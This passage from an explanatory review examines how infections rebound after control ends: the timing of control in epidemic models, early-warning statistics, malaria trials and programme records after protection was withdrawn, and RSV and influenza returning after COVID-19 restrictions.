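Di Lauro and colleagues simulated a measure that prevented 80% of transmission for twice the length of a typical infection, with R0 = 2.5. Starting very early delayed the epidemic but left its size and peak almost unchanged, because nearly everyone was still susceptible when the measure ended. Starting close to the natural peak reduced total infections the most. Starting somewhat earlier than that lowered the peak the most, with infections reaching the same height before the measure and in the rebound.

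They also modelled nine loosely connected communities. When each community responded to its own outbreak, the share of people who caught the infection fell from 75% to 63% in one example. Starting a measure everywhere at once was less effective, because some communities had already had their epidemic while in others it had barely begun.

Ketcheson proved that if control must end by a fixed date and the only goal is to minimise total infections, the best policy is to wait and then stop all transmission until that date. With R0 = 3 and three infectious periods left, control should begin when about 35% of people are susceptible, just above the threshold of 33%. Some epidemic overshoot always remains, because a few people are still infected when control ends. If there is no deadline, a milder measure can avoid the overshoot. In one of Ketcheson's examples, also with R0 = 3, a constant 46% cut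 in contacts leaves exactly a third of the population susceptible when the epidemic has died out, so contacts can then return to normal without a rebound.

A stricter measure is therefore not always better. *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A* found that when the starting date and length are fixed, a measure of intermediate strength leads to the fewest infections. A weak measure prevents too little transmission, while a very strong one leaves too many people susceptible when it ends.

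Choosing the right start date is difficult in practice. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, looked for the 28-day measure that would most reduce the peak of an epidemic similar to COVID-19. The best one lowered the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. Starting a week late removed nearly all of this benefit. Starting a week early also raised the peak, but by less, because the measure still slowed the first wave and the rebound was smaller than an uncontrolled epidemic.

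Morris and colleagues therefore recommend strong, early and preferably sustained control. Evain and Loeb (2023) instead conclude in *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology* that early measures should be milder, because a strong measure that starts early and then ends mostly postpones infections. They also prove that one long period of control leads to fewer infections than several short ones of the same strength and total length.

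The two recommendations rest on different assumptions. Evain and Loeb assume that control has to end and that no vaccine will arrive. Morris and colleagues are mainly concerned about missing the best date, and an early start leaves time to correct mistakes. Early and sustained control looks better for a disease with a vaccine on the way, but the case for waiting is stronger if no vaccine is likely and control can't last.

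By the same reasoning, authorities could limit the rebound of an endemic infection if they let it spread until R falls to about 1 and then apply a short, strict measure. In the 22% example, this could prevent many of the 19,000 infections that would otherwise follow the peak. It would not lower the peak, and it would require good estimates of how many people are still susceptible.

### Statistical warning signs

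Low case counts may still contain signs of an approaching outbreak. If R is below 1, an imported case starts a chain of infections that eventually dies out. Counting the imported case, the chain averages 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. As R approaches 1, the number of cases therefore varies more widely and takes longer to return to normal after each importation. Researchers call this critical slowing down and look for it in measures such as variance and autocorrelation, the similarity between one period's count and the next.

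Brett and Rohani combined eight such measures into a single risk score in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* (2020). They trained the method on simulated outbreaks and applied it to records of real diseases. England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell quickly, but a large outbreak followed in 2004 and 2005, mainly among people of university age. The national risk score crossed the warning threshold around 2000, about four years before the outbreak. The number of local authorities above the threshold also rose, from an average of fewer than five per week before 2000 to 23 at the start of 2004.

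A warning four years ahead could have left time for a vaccination campaign, but Brett and Rohani found this signal in old records, and nobody had to decide at the time whether to act on it. They caution that the score doesn't predict when an outbreak will happen or how large it will be. When they applied the method to whooping cough in the United States, it detected the disease's return in nearly all of the 37 states (counting Washington, DC) where it was resurging. It also raised alarms in 30% to 50% of the 12 states where they had found no resurgence.

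Results elsewhere vary widely. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies in *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*. The share of outbreaks detected in advance ranged from 3% to 100%, and the warning time from 10 days to 68 months. Only one study reported how often the indicators gave false alarms. Studies that found no signal may also have gone unpublished, which would make the indicators look better than they are. Much of the evidence comes from simulated outbreaks, and Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) note in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* that few studies show critical slowing down in real disease records.

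The method works best when R rises slowly, as it may when vaccination rates decline, immunity wanes or mosquitoes gradually become resistant to an insecticide. It is poorly suited to a programme that stops suddenly. In the main example, R doubles on the day control ends, so it never passes slowly through the values just below 1, where the warning signs would appear.

The signs also don't appear while strong control holds R well below 1, even if many susceptible people have accumulated. A blood survey that measures how many people lack immunity could reveal this build-up before the programme ends.

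## Malaria after protection was withdrawn: trials and programme records

A blood survey can't measure immunity to malaria as it can for measles. Antibodies show that a person has been exposed to the parasite, but they don't reliably predict who will resist it, as Prudhomme O'Meara, Breman and McKenzie (2005) note in *The promise and potential challenges of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria*. Researchers therefore measure lost immunity indirectly, by counting how many people fall ill after protection ends.

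People in places with heavy transmission catch malaria repeatedly, and each infection adds some protection. According to *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022), people first become protected against severe disease, then against ordinary bouts of fever, and finally against infection itself, though rarely completely. A fairly small number of infections seems to be enough to protect against severe disease.

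The SIR model fits malaria poorly because it treats a person as either susceptible or immune. In Busia, a district of eastern Uganda, tests in mid-2022 found parasites in 56% of samples from people over 15, yet these people fell ill with malaria only about once every two years (Kamya, Nankabirwa and colleagues, 2024, *Dramatic resurgence of malaria after 7 years of intensive vector control interventions*). Immunity to malaria prevents illness much better than it prevents infection, so losing it may mainly mean more illness from each infection.

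### Trials of preventive drugs in young children

The clearest evidence comes from trials that randomly assign children in the same community to a preventive drug or a placebo. When the drug stops, both groups are exposed to the same mosquitoes, so if the treated children then have more malaria, the likely reasons are lost immunity and chance. Records of whole programmes can't isolate the effect of lost immunity, because ending a programme also raises transmission for everyone.

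An early trial began in 1995 in Ifakara, Tanzania. Aponte, Menendez and colleagues (2007) report its long-term results in *Age Interactions in the Development of Naturally Acquired Immunity to Plasmodium falciparum*. The 415 infants in their analysis took either a weekly preventive drug or a placebo from two to twelve months of age, and the researchers tracked their illnesses until they were four.

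During treatment, the drug group had 0.31 episodes of malaria per child per year and the placebo group had 0.96. From the end of treatment until the age of 18 months, the drug group had malaria at about 1.8 times the rate of the placebo group, and its rate stayed higher for at least a year and a half after treatment. By the age of two, the two groups had had about the same number of episodes in total.

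By the age of four, the treated children had had 3.22 episodes on average and the others 3.02. The data are reasonably compatible with a difference anywhere from 0.21 fewer episodes per treated child to 0.59 more (the 95% confidence interval). The trial may have produced a small divorce effect, but a small lasting benefit is also possible. The drug prevented about half an episode per child in the first year, and the treated children then had about three quarters of an episode more than the others over the next three years.

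Severe malaria also rose after treatment, but for only about a year. By the age of four, the treated children had had an average of 0.47 severe episodes, against 0.59 in the placebo group (the interval for the difference ran from 0.27 fewer to 0.03 more). Severe anaemia was also slightly less common among the treated children. Infants are more likely than older children to become dangerously ill with malaria, so postponing their infections can help even if it doesn't reduce the total number.

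The trial was too small to settle whether the rebound caused deaths. Between the ages of two and four, ten children died in the treated group and three in the placebo group. Aponte and colleagues think the difference was most likely due to chance, but they had no information on the causes of death and don't rule out a temporary increase in risk. Only 62% of the children completed the four years.

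Children in a trial in The Gambia were protected for much longer, taking a similar drug every two weeks during the malaria season from as early as three months old and for up to five years. In the year after they stopped, they had 52% more malaria than the placebo group, and the increase was greatest among those who had taken the drug for the full period. Even so, Prudhomme O'Meara and colleagues report that overall mortality up to age ten was 15% lower in the treated group.

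Researchers later turned to intermittent preventive treatment, in which children receive a full course of malaria drugs at set intervals whether or not they are infected. Two trials with the same design tested it in 2008, one with 3,017 children in Mali and the other with 3,014 children in Burkina Faso. Dicko, Barry and colleagues (2011) describe the Mali trial in *Malaria Morbidity in Children in the Year after They Had Received Intermittent Preventive Treatment*, and Konaté, Yaro and colleagues (2011) describe the Burkina Faso trial in *Morbidity from Malaria in Children in the Year after They Had Received Intermittent Preventive Treatment*.

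The children were three months to five years old. They received three monthly courses of preventive drugs or placebos during one malaria season. The researchers counted cases again in the next season, when nobody received the drugs. Every child also had an insecticide-treated bed net.

In Burkina Faso, the children who had taken the drugs had 12% more malaria in the second season (interval 4% to 20%). In Mali they had 9% more (interval 1% less to 21% more). Konaté and colleagues conclude that treatment led to a small increase in Burkina Faso, while Dicko and colleagues conclude that it did not in Mali. But the two estimates are nearly the same, and the Malian interval only just includes zero, so it makes more sense to read both trials as evidence of a rise of about 10% than to suppose that malaria rebounded in only one country. An earlier pooled analysis of several such trials found an 11%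 increase, also with an interval that just included zero.

The results from Burkina Faso also suggest that the children who had taken the drugs became less able to control an infection but no easier to infect. In the second season, they were slightly less likely to carry parasites, but those who were infected had more parasites in their blood. The 12% increase in fevers includes only those with at least 5,000 parasites per microlitre of blood. When fevers with any parasites are counted, the increase is only 4%, which could be due to chance.

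The increase was small compared with the benefit. In Burkina Faso, the treated children had 175 more episodes than the placebo group in the second season, after treatment had reduced malaria by 70% in the first. If the placebo group had about as much malaria in the first season as in the second, the drugs prevented more than a thousand episodes.

Odhiambo, Hamel and colleagues found no rebound on most measures in western Kenya (*Intermittent Preventive Treatment in Infants for the Prevention of Malaria*, 2010). They gave 1,365 infants one of three drug combinations or a placebo at 10 weeks, 14 weeks and nine months. Between 10 and 24 months of age, the placebo group had 1.61 malaria episodes per child per year, while the two groups that had received longer-acting combinations had 1.58 and 1.60.

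The third group, which had received a short-acting combination, had 64% more episodes with high parasite counts than the placebo group (interval 11% to 143%). Odhiambo and colleagues suspect this was due to chance, and they are probably right. This combination gave the least protection in the first year, so it should have reduced immunity the least, and one misleading result among fifteen comparisons would be unsurprising.

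The Kenyan trial was also a weak test of the idea. Even the longer-acting drugs prevented only about a quarter of malaria episodes in the first year, so the treated infants missed few of the infections that build immunity.

### Continuous and intermittent protection

The table compares malaria in the treated children with malaria in the placebo group, first during treatment and then after it.

| Trial | Protection | During treatment | After treatment |
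|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Weekly drug for ten months | 68% less | 80% more, to age 18 months |
| The Gambia | Drug every two weeks in season, up to five years | 65% less | 52% more in the next year |
| Burkina Faso | Three monthly courses | 70% less | 12% more in the next season |
| Mali | Three monthly courses | 82% less | 9% more in the next season |
| Kenya (longer-acting drugs) | Three courses in the first nine months of life | 22–25% less | 1% less, to age two |

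The two trials with frequent, regular doses had by far the largest rebounds. Prudhomme O'Meara and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Weekly doses are meant to always keep enough drug in the blood to stop parasites from multiplying, so a child is rarely infected and builds little immunity. An intermittent course clears any existing infection and protects the child for some weeks, then wears off. In Kenya the protection lasted five to eight weeks, which left a gap of several months before the last course, at nine months. Children can catch malaria in such a gap and build some immunity, while still having fewer infections overall.

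This works only if infectious mosquitoes bite during the gaps between courses. Where transmission is low, a child may go from one course to the next without an infectious bite, and then gains no more immunity than under continuous treatment.

The trials in the table also differed in the children's ages, the length of treatment and the amount of malaria around them, so the table can't prove the explanation. Another trial in Ifakara allows a closer comparison. It gave infants three courses of a different drug in their first nine months, and reduced malaria by 59% in the first year, about as much as the weekly drug had. No rebound followed, and the treated children also had about a third less malaria in their second year. However, transmission in the area was falling at the time, which may explain the lasting benefit, and later trials haven't reproduced that benefit.

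Other results fit the explanation badly. Greenwood and colleagues describe a Ugandan trial in which some children received a preventive drug every four weeks until the age of two and others every twelve weeks. The children dosed every four weeks had less malaria both during treatment and in the year after it, although they had presumably avoided more infections.

Malaria has also rebounded after a single dose. In a trial in The Gambia where whole villages were treated once, children under 11 had 60% less malaria over the first six weeks but 69% more in the third month. A few weeks without infection seems too short to lose much immunity.

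In a similar trial in Mali, the treated group had about twice as much malaria as the placebo group in the third month. Part of that gap may be because the trial counted only each person's first episode. By the third month, many of the most vulnerable people in the placebo group had already had a first episode and were no longer counted, while similar people in the treated group had not yet had one.

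How suddenly protection ends may also matter. Drugs leave the body within weeks, whereas the insecticide on a bed net wears off gradually and the net develops holes. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that children with ageing nets have mild infections while they are still partly protected, and so build immunity before the protection is gone. Studies of nets have found no increase in malaria deaths among older children. *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* (Glossop, Peto and Adhikari, 2025) cites a follow-up in which a programme to improve net use cut child mortality by 22%, and six years later mortality was about the same with or without the programme.

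Vaccines also lose their effect gradually, but a rebound has followed at least one of them. RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended, protects young children well for about a year, and then its protection fades. Among children followed for up to seven years at a site in Burkina Faso, those who were vaccinated eventually had more uncomplicated malaria than those who were not, though not more severe malaria. A seven-year study found the same reversal about five years after vaccination among children with above-average exposure, and the vaccine's efficacy over the whole period was only 4.4%.

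A vaccine controls malaria by giving immunity, but this immunity may not last as long as the natural immunity it replaces. While vaccinated children are protected, unvaccinated children catch malaria and become less likely to fall ill when infected again. The difference in illness between the groups can therefore shrink and then reverse, even if the vaccine does no harm. *Background malaria incidence and parasitemia during the three-dose RTS,S/AS01 vaccination series* (2023) suggests that this is a large part of why RTS,S appears less effective where malaria is common.

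For many years, the World Health Organization discouraged preventive drugs for young children in malarial areas, partly because it feared a rebound, but it now recommends several such programmes despite the risk. Littmann, Achu and colleagues (2024), in *Making the most of malaria chemoprevention*, judge that the rebound is real but smaller than the benefit, but warn that it will probably grow as protection becomes longer and more complete. A modelling study, *Public health impact of current and proposed age-expanded perennial malaria chemoprevention* (2025), also predicts a net benefit up to the age of five.

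The trials mostly support the claim by Greenwood and colleagues that the benefits have far outweighed the risk in every study so far. The exception is ordinary malaria in the Tanzanian trial of weekly treatment, where the rebound cancelled the whole gain. The case for the drug in that trial depends on differences in severe malaria and anaemia that were small enough to be due to chance. It is also unclear what happens when a child has seasonal treatment every year until the age of five and then stops. Millions of children now receive this treatment, but when Greenwood and colleagues wrote, nobody had published a formal study of the years after it ends.

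### When whole programmes stop

Greenwood and colleagues call the pattern in these trials delayed malaria. Children protected up to a certain age build less immunity than they otherwise would, and they get some of their malaria later. Greenwood and colleagues use the term resurgent malaria for what happens when malaria control ends across a whole population while the mosquitoes that carry the disease are still there. Transmission then rises for everyone, and cases return towards their old level.

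Lost immunity can contribute to both, but resurgence can happen without it. Spraying the inside walls of houses with insecticide doesn't immunise anyone, so R rises as soon as the insecticide wears off, even if immunity hasn't changed. Greenwood and colleagues expect lost immunity to matter less in this case, because many adults became immune before the programme began and may still be protected when it ends.

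Resurgence is very common. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), a literature review, found 75 cases in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Weakened control was reported as at least a partial cause in 68 of them, most often because money ran out. Resistance to drugs or insecticides was reported as a cause in 24 cases, and conditions that had become more favourable to malaria in 44. Most of these explanations were assertions, and only 45 of the 273 that the review collected came with a detailed analysis.

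Some malaria programmes lost funding because they had succeeded. In Thailand, foreign aid for malaria control ended in 1970, after the share of blood tests positive for malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Six years later, it was 8%. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to 7 in the 1960s, when the disease no longer seemed a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

These records rarely show malaria rising above its pre-control level. Cohen and colleagues counted any sustained rise after a period of suppression, whatever level it reached, and they describe an overshoot caused by lost immunity as hypothetical. India had an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century and about 100,000 in 1965. When supplies of the insecticide DDT fell short, cases climbed to six million by 1976, which was sixty times the 1965 figure but only 6% of the early twentieth-century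 estimate.

A project at Garki in northern Nigeria in the 1970s combined spraying with preventive drugs in an area of very high transmission. After it ended, malaria quickly returned to its earlier level. China is a possible exception. Its reported cases fell from 6.8 million in 1954 to 1.6 million in 1959, then rose past the 1954 figure to ten million in 1960. But natural disasters had struck in the meantime, so the excess may not have come from lost immunity.

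After about five years of regular spraying in ten districts of northern Uganda, the programme moved its resources elsewhere in 2014. Namuganga, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tracked confirmed malaria cases at three health centres there in *The impact of stopping and starting indoor residual spraying on malaria burden*. Cases stayed low for four or five months after the last round of spraying and then climbed. Between 10 and 31 months after that round, they were about five times as high as before (interval 3.7 to 7.5).

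The fivefold rise is measured against the last months of regular spraying, so it shows how much malaria the spraying had been preventing. The analysis doesn't include earlier data, so we can't tell from it whether malaria rose above its level before spraying began.

A second part of the study tests this more closely. The same districts had a single round of spraying in 2017, and Namuganga and colleagues compared subsequent cases at nine health centres with those in the year before the round, when malaria had already returned. Cases fell by more than 80%, stayed low for nearly two years and then rose to 1.06 times the earlier level (interval 0.92 to 1.21). Nearly two years of suppression produced no clear overshoot, although the data can't exclude one of up to about 20%. Uganda also distributed free bed nets during this time, which might have hidden a small excess.

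Houses on Bioko Island, a part of Equatorial Guinea with about 270,000 people, had been sprayed since 2004, but delays in funding negotiations halted spraying and most other prevention for much of 2024. Galick, Hergott and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* that confirmed malaria cases that year were 41% above the average for 2021 to 2023. The share of people who tested positive in the yearly survey rose from 12.9% to 15.9%.

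Spraying resumed in late September, and by the end of the year monthly cases were back to roughly what the researchers would have expected without the interruption. A new public hospital that opened in January 2024 may have added to the number of recorded cases. But malaria cases at that hospital also fell once spraying resumed, and the household survey didn't depend on hospital records.

This return was also partial. Infection rose only to its level of about ten years earlier, when the spraying programme had already run for ten years. One missed year is too short for many people to lose much immunity, so renewed transmission is enough to explain the rise.

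### Tororo District

In Tororo, a district of eastern Uganda, malaria rose well above its level before spraying began. Kamya and colleagues tracked confirmed cases at Nagongera Health Center from 2011 to 2023. The centre averaged 419 cases a month in the three years before spraying and 56 after five years of it. Between March 2022 and February 2023, it averaged 1,591 a month, nearly four times the average before spraying.

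Tororo, however, never stopped spraying. In March 2020 the programme switched from Actellic, the insecticide it had used since 2016, to products based on clothianidin. Cases began to rise gradually that year, and much faster after the second round in 2021. The programme went back to Actellic in March 2023, and the health centre had only 155 cases that September.

The researchers also followed 667 people in Tororo and in neighbouring Busia, which has never had spraying. In the part of Tororo away from the border, malaria rose from 0.36 episodes per person per year in mid-2021 to 2.97 a year later, then fell to 0.70 after the return to Actellic. Malaria in Busia didn't change significantly. A regional cause such as unusual weather would probably have affected both districts, so the new insecticide is the most likely reason control failed.

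The main mosquito species in Tororo also changed, from *Anopheles gambiae* before spraying to *Anopheles funestus* during the resurgence. *Funestus* had made up only 4% of the catch before spraying. Mosquitoes of this species from a nearby district largely survived clothianidin, but Actellic killed them. They were also about 50% more likely than the other main species to carry malaria parasites that could infect people.

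This makes the comparison with the old level hard to interpret. In the SIR model, R0 stays the same, so a peak above the endemic level points to a build-up of susceptible people. If a more dangerous mosquito had replaced the original one in Tororo, R0 may have risen, and cases could have passed their old level even if nobody had lost immunity.

Kamya and colleagues suggest that lost immunity made the resurgence worse, partly because adults also had a lot of malaria. Their data allow a comparison with Busia, where people had never had a break from heavy exposure. If adults in Tororo had lost much of their immunity, they should have made up a larger share of the sick than adults in Busia did. But in mid-2022, people over 15 had malaria about a quarter as often as children under five in Tororo, and slightly more than a quarter as often in Busia. This isn't strong evidence against lost immunity,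 because Tororo's young children had grown up with little malaria and may have been unusually vulnerable too, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

However, traps in Tororo away from the border caught about 1.6 *Anopheles* mosquitoes per night in the same months, compared with about 6.5 in Busia, even though people in Tororo had twice as much malaria. The infection rate was higher in *funestus*, but not by enough to make up for a fourfold difference in mosquito numbers, so people in Tororo may well have fallen ill more easily. But the traps don't measure bites directly, and they may catch some species better than others.

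Lost immunity therefore probably contributed to the rebound in Tororo, but nobody has measured how much. As a rough comparison, the largest rebound in the drug trials that gave repeated doses was 80%, after ten months of weekly treatment, while cases in Tororo rose to 280% above their old level. Seven years is much longer than ten months, so lost immunity could have had a larger effect there, but the failed insecticide and the new mosquito are easier to demonstrate.

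The rebound at Nagongera may have been large enough to cancel the programme's whole gain. Namuganga and colleagues report that the health centre averaged 85 cases a month over the first 59 months of spraying. Compared with the old rate of 419 a month, that is about 20,000 cases prevented, while the worst year of the resurgence added about 14,000. But the centre averaged only 278 cases a month in the last year before spraying. Compared with that rate, the programme prevented about 11,000 cases and the worst year added nearly 16,000. These estimates don't account for population growth or changes in how many people visited the centre, so they can't show whether the programme prevented more cases in the district than the resurgence added.

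Good treatment limited the harm among people in the study, who had free access to a clinic that was open every day. Only four of their 2,266 malaria episodes were severe. A nearby hospital reported severe malaria in older children during the same resurgence, with unusual complications such as jaundice.

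## Respiratory infections after COVID-19 restrictions ended

Government restrictions against COVID-19 in 2020 also slowed other infections that spread through close contact. Most were endemic, so many people already had some immunity. The restrictions therefore provide a natural experiment in non-immunising control, on a far larger scale than any malaria programme. Some researchers published forecasts before the results were known. But almost every country restricted contact at about the same time, which left no comparison group, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the pandemic. Their conclusions depend heavily on that estimate.

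### The 2020 forecast

In June 2020, Baker and colleagues forecast how RSV and influenza would return in the United States. They estimated how much the restrictions had reduced transmission from the share of laboratory tests that found the virus, rather than from case counts, because people were visiting doctors less often. In Florida, where RSV normally circulates all year, that share fell almost to zero in March 2020. They concluded that RSV transmission had fallen by at least 20%. A 20% cut would lower R from an average of 1 to 0.8.

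They then simulated RSV in more than 300 US counties and Mexican states, with a 20% cut in transmission lasting either six months or a year. The number of susceptible people grew during the cut, and large outbreaks followed, most likely peaking in the winter of 2021–22. Longer restrictions usually led to larger outbreaks, but the effect also depended on the timing of the RSV season. In New York, a six-month cut led to a large outbreak the following winter, while a year-long cut led to a longer and less intense one.

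The influenza forecast was less certain. In a simulation for New York, a year of restrictions led to an epidemic that began in the summer. When the simulation assumed transmissibility at the low end of the plausible range, a large outbreak followed in 2021. The simulation ignored differences between influenza strains. Baker said in Princeton University's *Large delayed outbreaks of endemic diseases possible following COVID-19 controls* (2020) that vaccines could also make a big difference.

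### How RSV came back

Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, admitted between 2,008 and 2,421 children under five with RSV in each of the three seasons before the pandemic (Fitzpatrick, Buchan and colleagues, *Pediatric Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations, 2017-2023*, 2024). In 2020–21 they admitted 11. Baker and colleagues had forecast the peak for the next season, but admissions were about normal, at 1,972. The large outbreak came a year later. It peaked more than a month early, and hospitals had admitted 4,977 children by the end of March 2023.

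The timing varied widely elsewhere. Australia had an RSV surge in its summer of 2020–21. England had one in the summer of 2021 and then less RSV than expected the following winter, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. In the Netherlands, RSV returned in the summer of 2021 and then circulated all year round (*Year-Round Respiratory Syncytial Virus Transmission in The Netherlands Following the COVID-19 Pandemic*). An unusually large and early surge followed across the northern hemisphere in 2022–23.

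Baker and colleagues were therefore right that RSV would return in large and sometimes badly timed outbreaks, but in many places the largest came a year later than they forecast. One likely reason is that they simulated a fixed cut in transmission lasting at most a year, whereas some disruption to US schools continued for almost two. They had also warned that the pandemic's course was too uncertain for precise predictions.

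In the Chinese province of Henan, RSV returned after a much shorter break. It had circulated at normal levels in 2021, and the strictest restrictions lasted only from March 2022 to January 2023. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Six-year epidemiological dynamics of human respiratory syncytial virus infections in children*, analysed tests from 80,920 children at one hospital. RSV tests were positive in 16% of cases in 2021, 3% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. In April 2023, 57% were positive, compared with fewer than 5% in a normal April.

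The share of tested children with RSV then dropped to 7% in 2024. The SIR model predicts such a quiet period after a large outbreak. But the hospital also tested three times as many children in 2024 as in 2023. If doctors had begun to test children with milder symptoms, the share might have fallen even without a quiet period.

### Influenza in 116 countries

In *Immunity Debt for Seasonal Influenza After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for an immunity gap, often called immunity debt, which is a shortfall in population immunity after a period of low exposure. They compared laboratory-confirmed influenza in 116 countries with each country's weekly average from 2012 to 2019, and weighted the results by population.

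Under restrictions, winter cases were 46% below the pre-restriction average (interval 16% to 71%). After restrictions ended, cases were 132% above that average in the first winter (35% to 256%) and 161% above it in the first summer (32% to 382%).

Chen and colleagues also scored how strict each country had been, using an index that combines nine kinds of measure, such as school closures and travel controls. Countries with stricter rules tended to have larger winter rebounds, but strictness explained only 14% to 17% of the variation. They tested this link only in countries where influenza had risen significantly, which excluded any country that had strict rules and no rebound. Such countries would be the best evidence against the link.

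The headline figure of 132% has several weaknesses. It defines "winter" as January to March and October to December, even in the southern hemisphere, where those months are mostly spring and summer. South America had the largest "winter" increase, at 715%, but during its actual influenza season, cases were 28% below the old average (interval: 59% below to 21% above). A large percentage increase outside the influenza season may represent few extra cases.

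Many countries also expanded their laboratories during the pandemic, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have inflated the increases. In Malaysia, recorded winter influenza cases were about twenty times the old average. Much of that rise was probably due to more testing, because if only 5% of Malaysians used to catch influenza in those months, a real twentyfold increase would have infected the entire population.

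The paper's counts conflict as well. Chen and colleagues report in one place that winter cases rose in 50 of the 116 countries (43%), and in another that they rose in almost 70%. The smaller number may include only statistically significant increases. They also write that influenza A decreased in 80 countries that winter, but they may have meant "increased", since 80 is 69% of 116.

To check their results, the researchers repeated the analysis with records from family doctors in six European countries. One of the six is Spain, although their description of the methods excludes it. These records showed no increase in the first winter after restrictions ended, but did show one in the first summer in Belgium, France, Italy and Romania. The records begin in 2018, so they provide only two years for comparison, but they may depend less on how many laboratory tests each country carried out.

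Influenza clearly returned strongly in some countries, including China and the United States. There is much weaker evidence that it more than doubled worldwide, or that an immunity gap caused most of the increase. Chen and colleagues assume that people's contacts went back to normal, and they attribute all influenza above the old average to immunity debt. They would therefore attribute any increase caused by extra testing or socialising to lost immunity.

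### Large peaks and missing infections

Even an accurate figure for the first winter would leave out the infections that people avoided in earlier years. Brett and Rohani counted both, using US reports of 24 infectious diseases, including whooping cough, gonorrhoea and tick-borne infections. For each disease in each state, they fitted a statistical model to about six years of data from before March 2020 and projected it forward as if there had been no pandemic. They kept the 298 combinations of disease and state for which the model matched the earlier data well enough.

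They then compared reported cases with the projection, year by year and as a running total since March 2020. The running comparison resembles the RCI that Hollingsworth and colleagues use to define the divorce effect, but it counts only reported cases, not all infections.

How far reports fell below projections depended mostly on how each disease spreads. In New York state, reports of influenza A were 82% below the projection for the rest of 2020, and whooping cough was 77% below. Shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection, was 46% below. Gonorrhoea was only 1% below, which suggests that disease reporting had not collapsed.

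Brett and Rohani grouped the diseases by whether people catch them through the air, through sex, or from animals or the environment. At the end of 2023, the median running total was still below the projection in all three groups. They left influenza out of the airborne group because it behaved so differently. Influenza A rebounded above the projection in some states, such as Nebraska and Hawaii, but its seasons were smaller than expected in others, such as Michigan. Influenza B was still below the projection in all but two states at the start of 2024.

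The total over several years can be lower even with a large seasonal peak, because one bad winter may not make up for several quiet ones. The table shows this for RSV, using hospital admissions per 100,000 children in Ontario and Korea. The Korean figures come from *Shifts in Influenza and Respiratory Syncytial Virus Infection Patterns in Korea* (Park, Choi and Cowling, 2025).

| Season | Ontario, under 5 | Korea, ages 1 to 6 |
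|---|---|---|
| Average of 2017–18 to 2019–20 | 319 | 265 |
| 2020–21 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | 289 | 138 |
| 2022–23 | 770 | 358 |
| 2023–24 | not reported | 178 |

Korean children aged one to six had 35% more hospital admissions than average in 2022–23, but over all four seasons combined they had 36% fewer than average. A hospital doctor in 2022–23 could correctly report an unusually bad season even though many fewer children than usual had been admitted since the pandemic began.

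Ontario had about 11% more admissions over the three seasons than in three average pre-pandemic seasons, so the rebound more than cancelled the earlier reduction. This might be a small divorce effect. But admissions had been rising before the pandemic, and the total was about 14% lower than if that rise had continued in a straight line. Three pre-pandemic seasons are too few to establish a trend, so the Ontario data don't show whether restrictions increased or reduced total admissions.

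The same problem affects Brett and Rohani's estimates. Sexually transmitted infections had been rising before 2020, and Brett and Rohani projected that the rise would continue. It stopped for reasons they can't explain, so part of the apparent deficit may have nothing to do with restrictions. The 24 diseases they studied also don't include RSV, which had some of the clearest rebounds, and their totals end before the large whooping cough outbreaks of 2024. Their conclusion that restrictions did not lead to an overall excess of other diseases is well supported for most of the airborne infections they studied, up to the end of 2023.

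Later influenza infections might not replace all those that people avoided, because immunity to influenza fades fairly quickly. Someone who avoids influenza for three winters is susceptible when it returns, but no more so than someone whose immunity faded after one. If a disease gives long-lasting immunity, a person who avoids infection stays susceptible until they catch it, so more of the avoided infections can happen later.

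### How quickly old patterns returned

An infection may reappear long before its outbreaks return to their usual size and season. *Susceptible host dynamics explain pathogen resilience to perturbations* predicts when each common respiratory infection should return to its earlier pattern. The predictions correctly distinguished infections that should already have returned to normal from those that needed longer.

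The study links faster replacement of susceptible people to a faster return, which fits what happened to several common cold viruses. Brett and Rohani cite a Washington state study in which rhinoviruses, enteroviruses and adenoviruses were the first to rebound after lockdown. Some researchers think these viruses survive better outside the body or pass more easily through masks. Brett and Rohani argue that short-lived immunity and a short time between one infection and the next would be enough to explain the early rebound.

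The restrictions may have had a longer-lasting effect on infections that have not returned on schedule. An earlier version of the resilience study suggests that some infections may be settling into a different cycle. In Baker and colleagues' simulation of Boulder County, Colorado, a year of restrictions had moved RSV to a new pattern of outbreaks. Measles in London may be a historical example. According to Princeton University, it changed from yearly outbreaks to outbreaks every two years after the control measures of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

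The number of susceptible people does not explain which infection returns first. In Korea, RSV returned in the 2021–22 season and influenza a year later. The simple models predict the opposite order. With the values Baker, Saad-Roy and colleagues used, a year without transmission would raise R to about 1.6 for the influenza-like infection but only to 1.1 for the RSV-like one.

Park and colleagues suggest that the restrictions reduced RSV less than influenza because RSV survives longer on surfaces and children shed it for longer. International travel probably mattered too, since influenza depends heavily on new strains arriving from abroad.

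The order in which infections returned also varied from place to place. In Hangzhou, China, influenza A rebounded quickly, and the share of tests positive for it rose from 3.8% before the pandemic to 19.1% afterwards. RSV recovered late or only partly there (*Shifts in acute respiratory pathogen epidemiology*), but it rebounded hugely in Henan in 2023. Brett and Rohani's models suggest that the pandemic's effects on other infections are unlikely to last more than about six years.

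### Antibodies and the age of patients

Blood samples provide more direct evidence that immunity fell than case counts, which can only suggest it. Baker's co-author Jessica Metcalf called for surveys of blood samples when the forecast came out.

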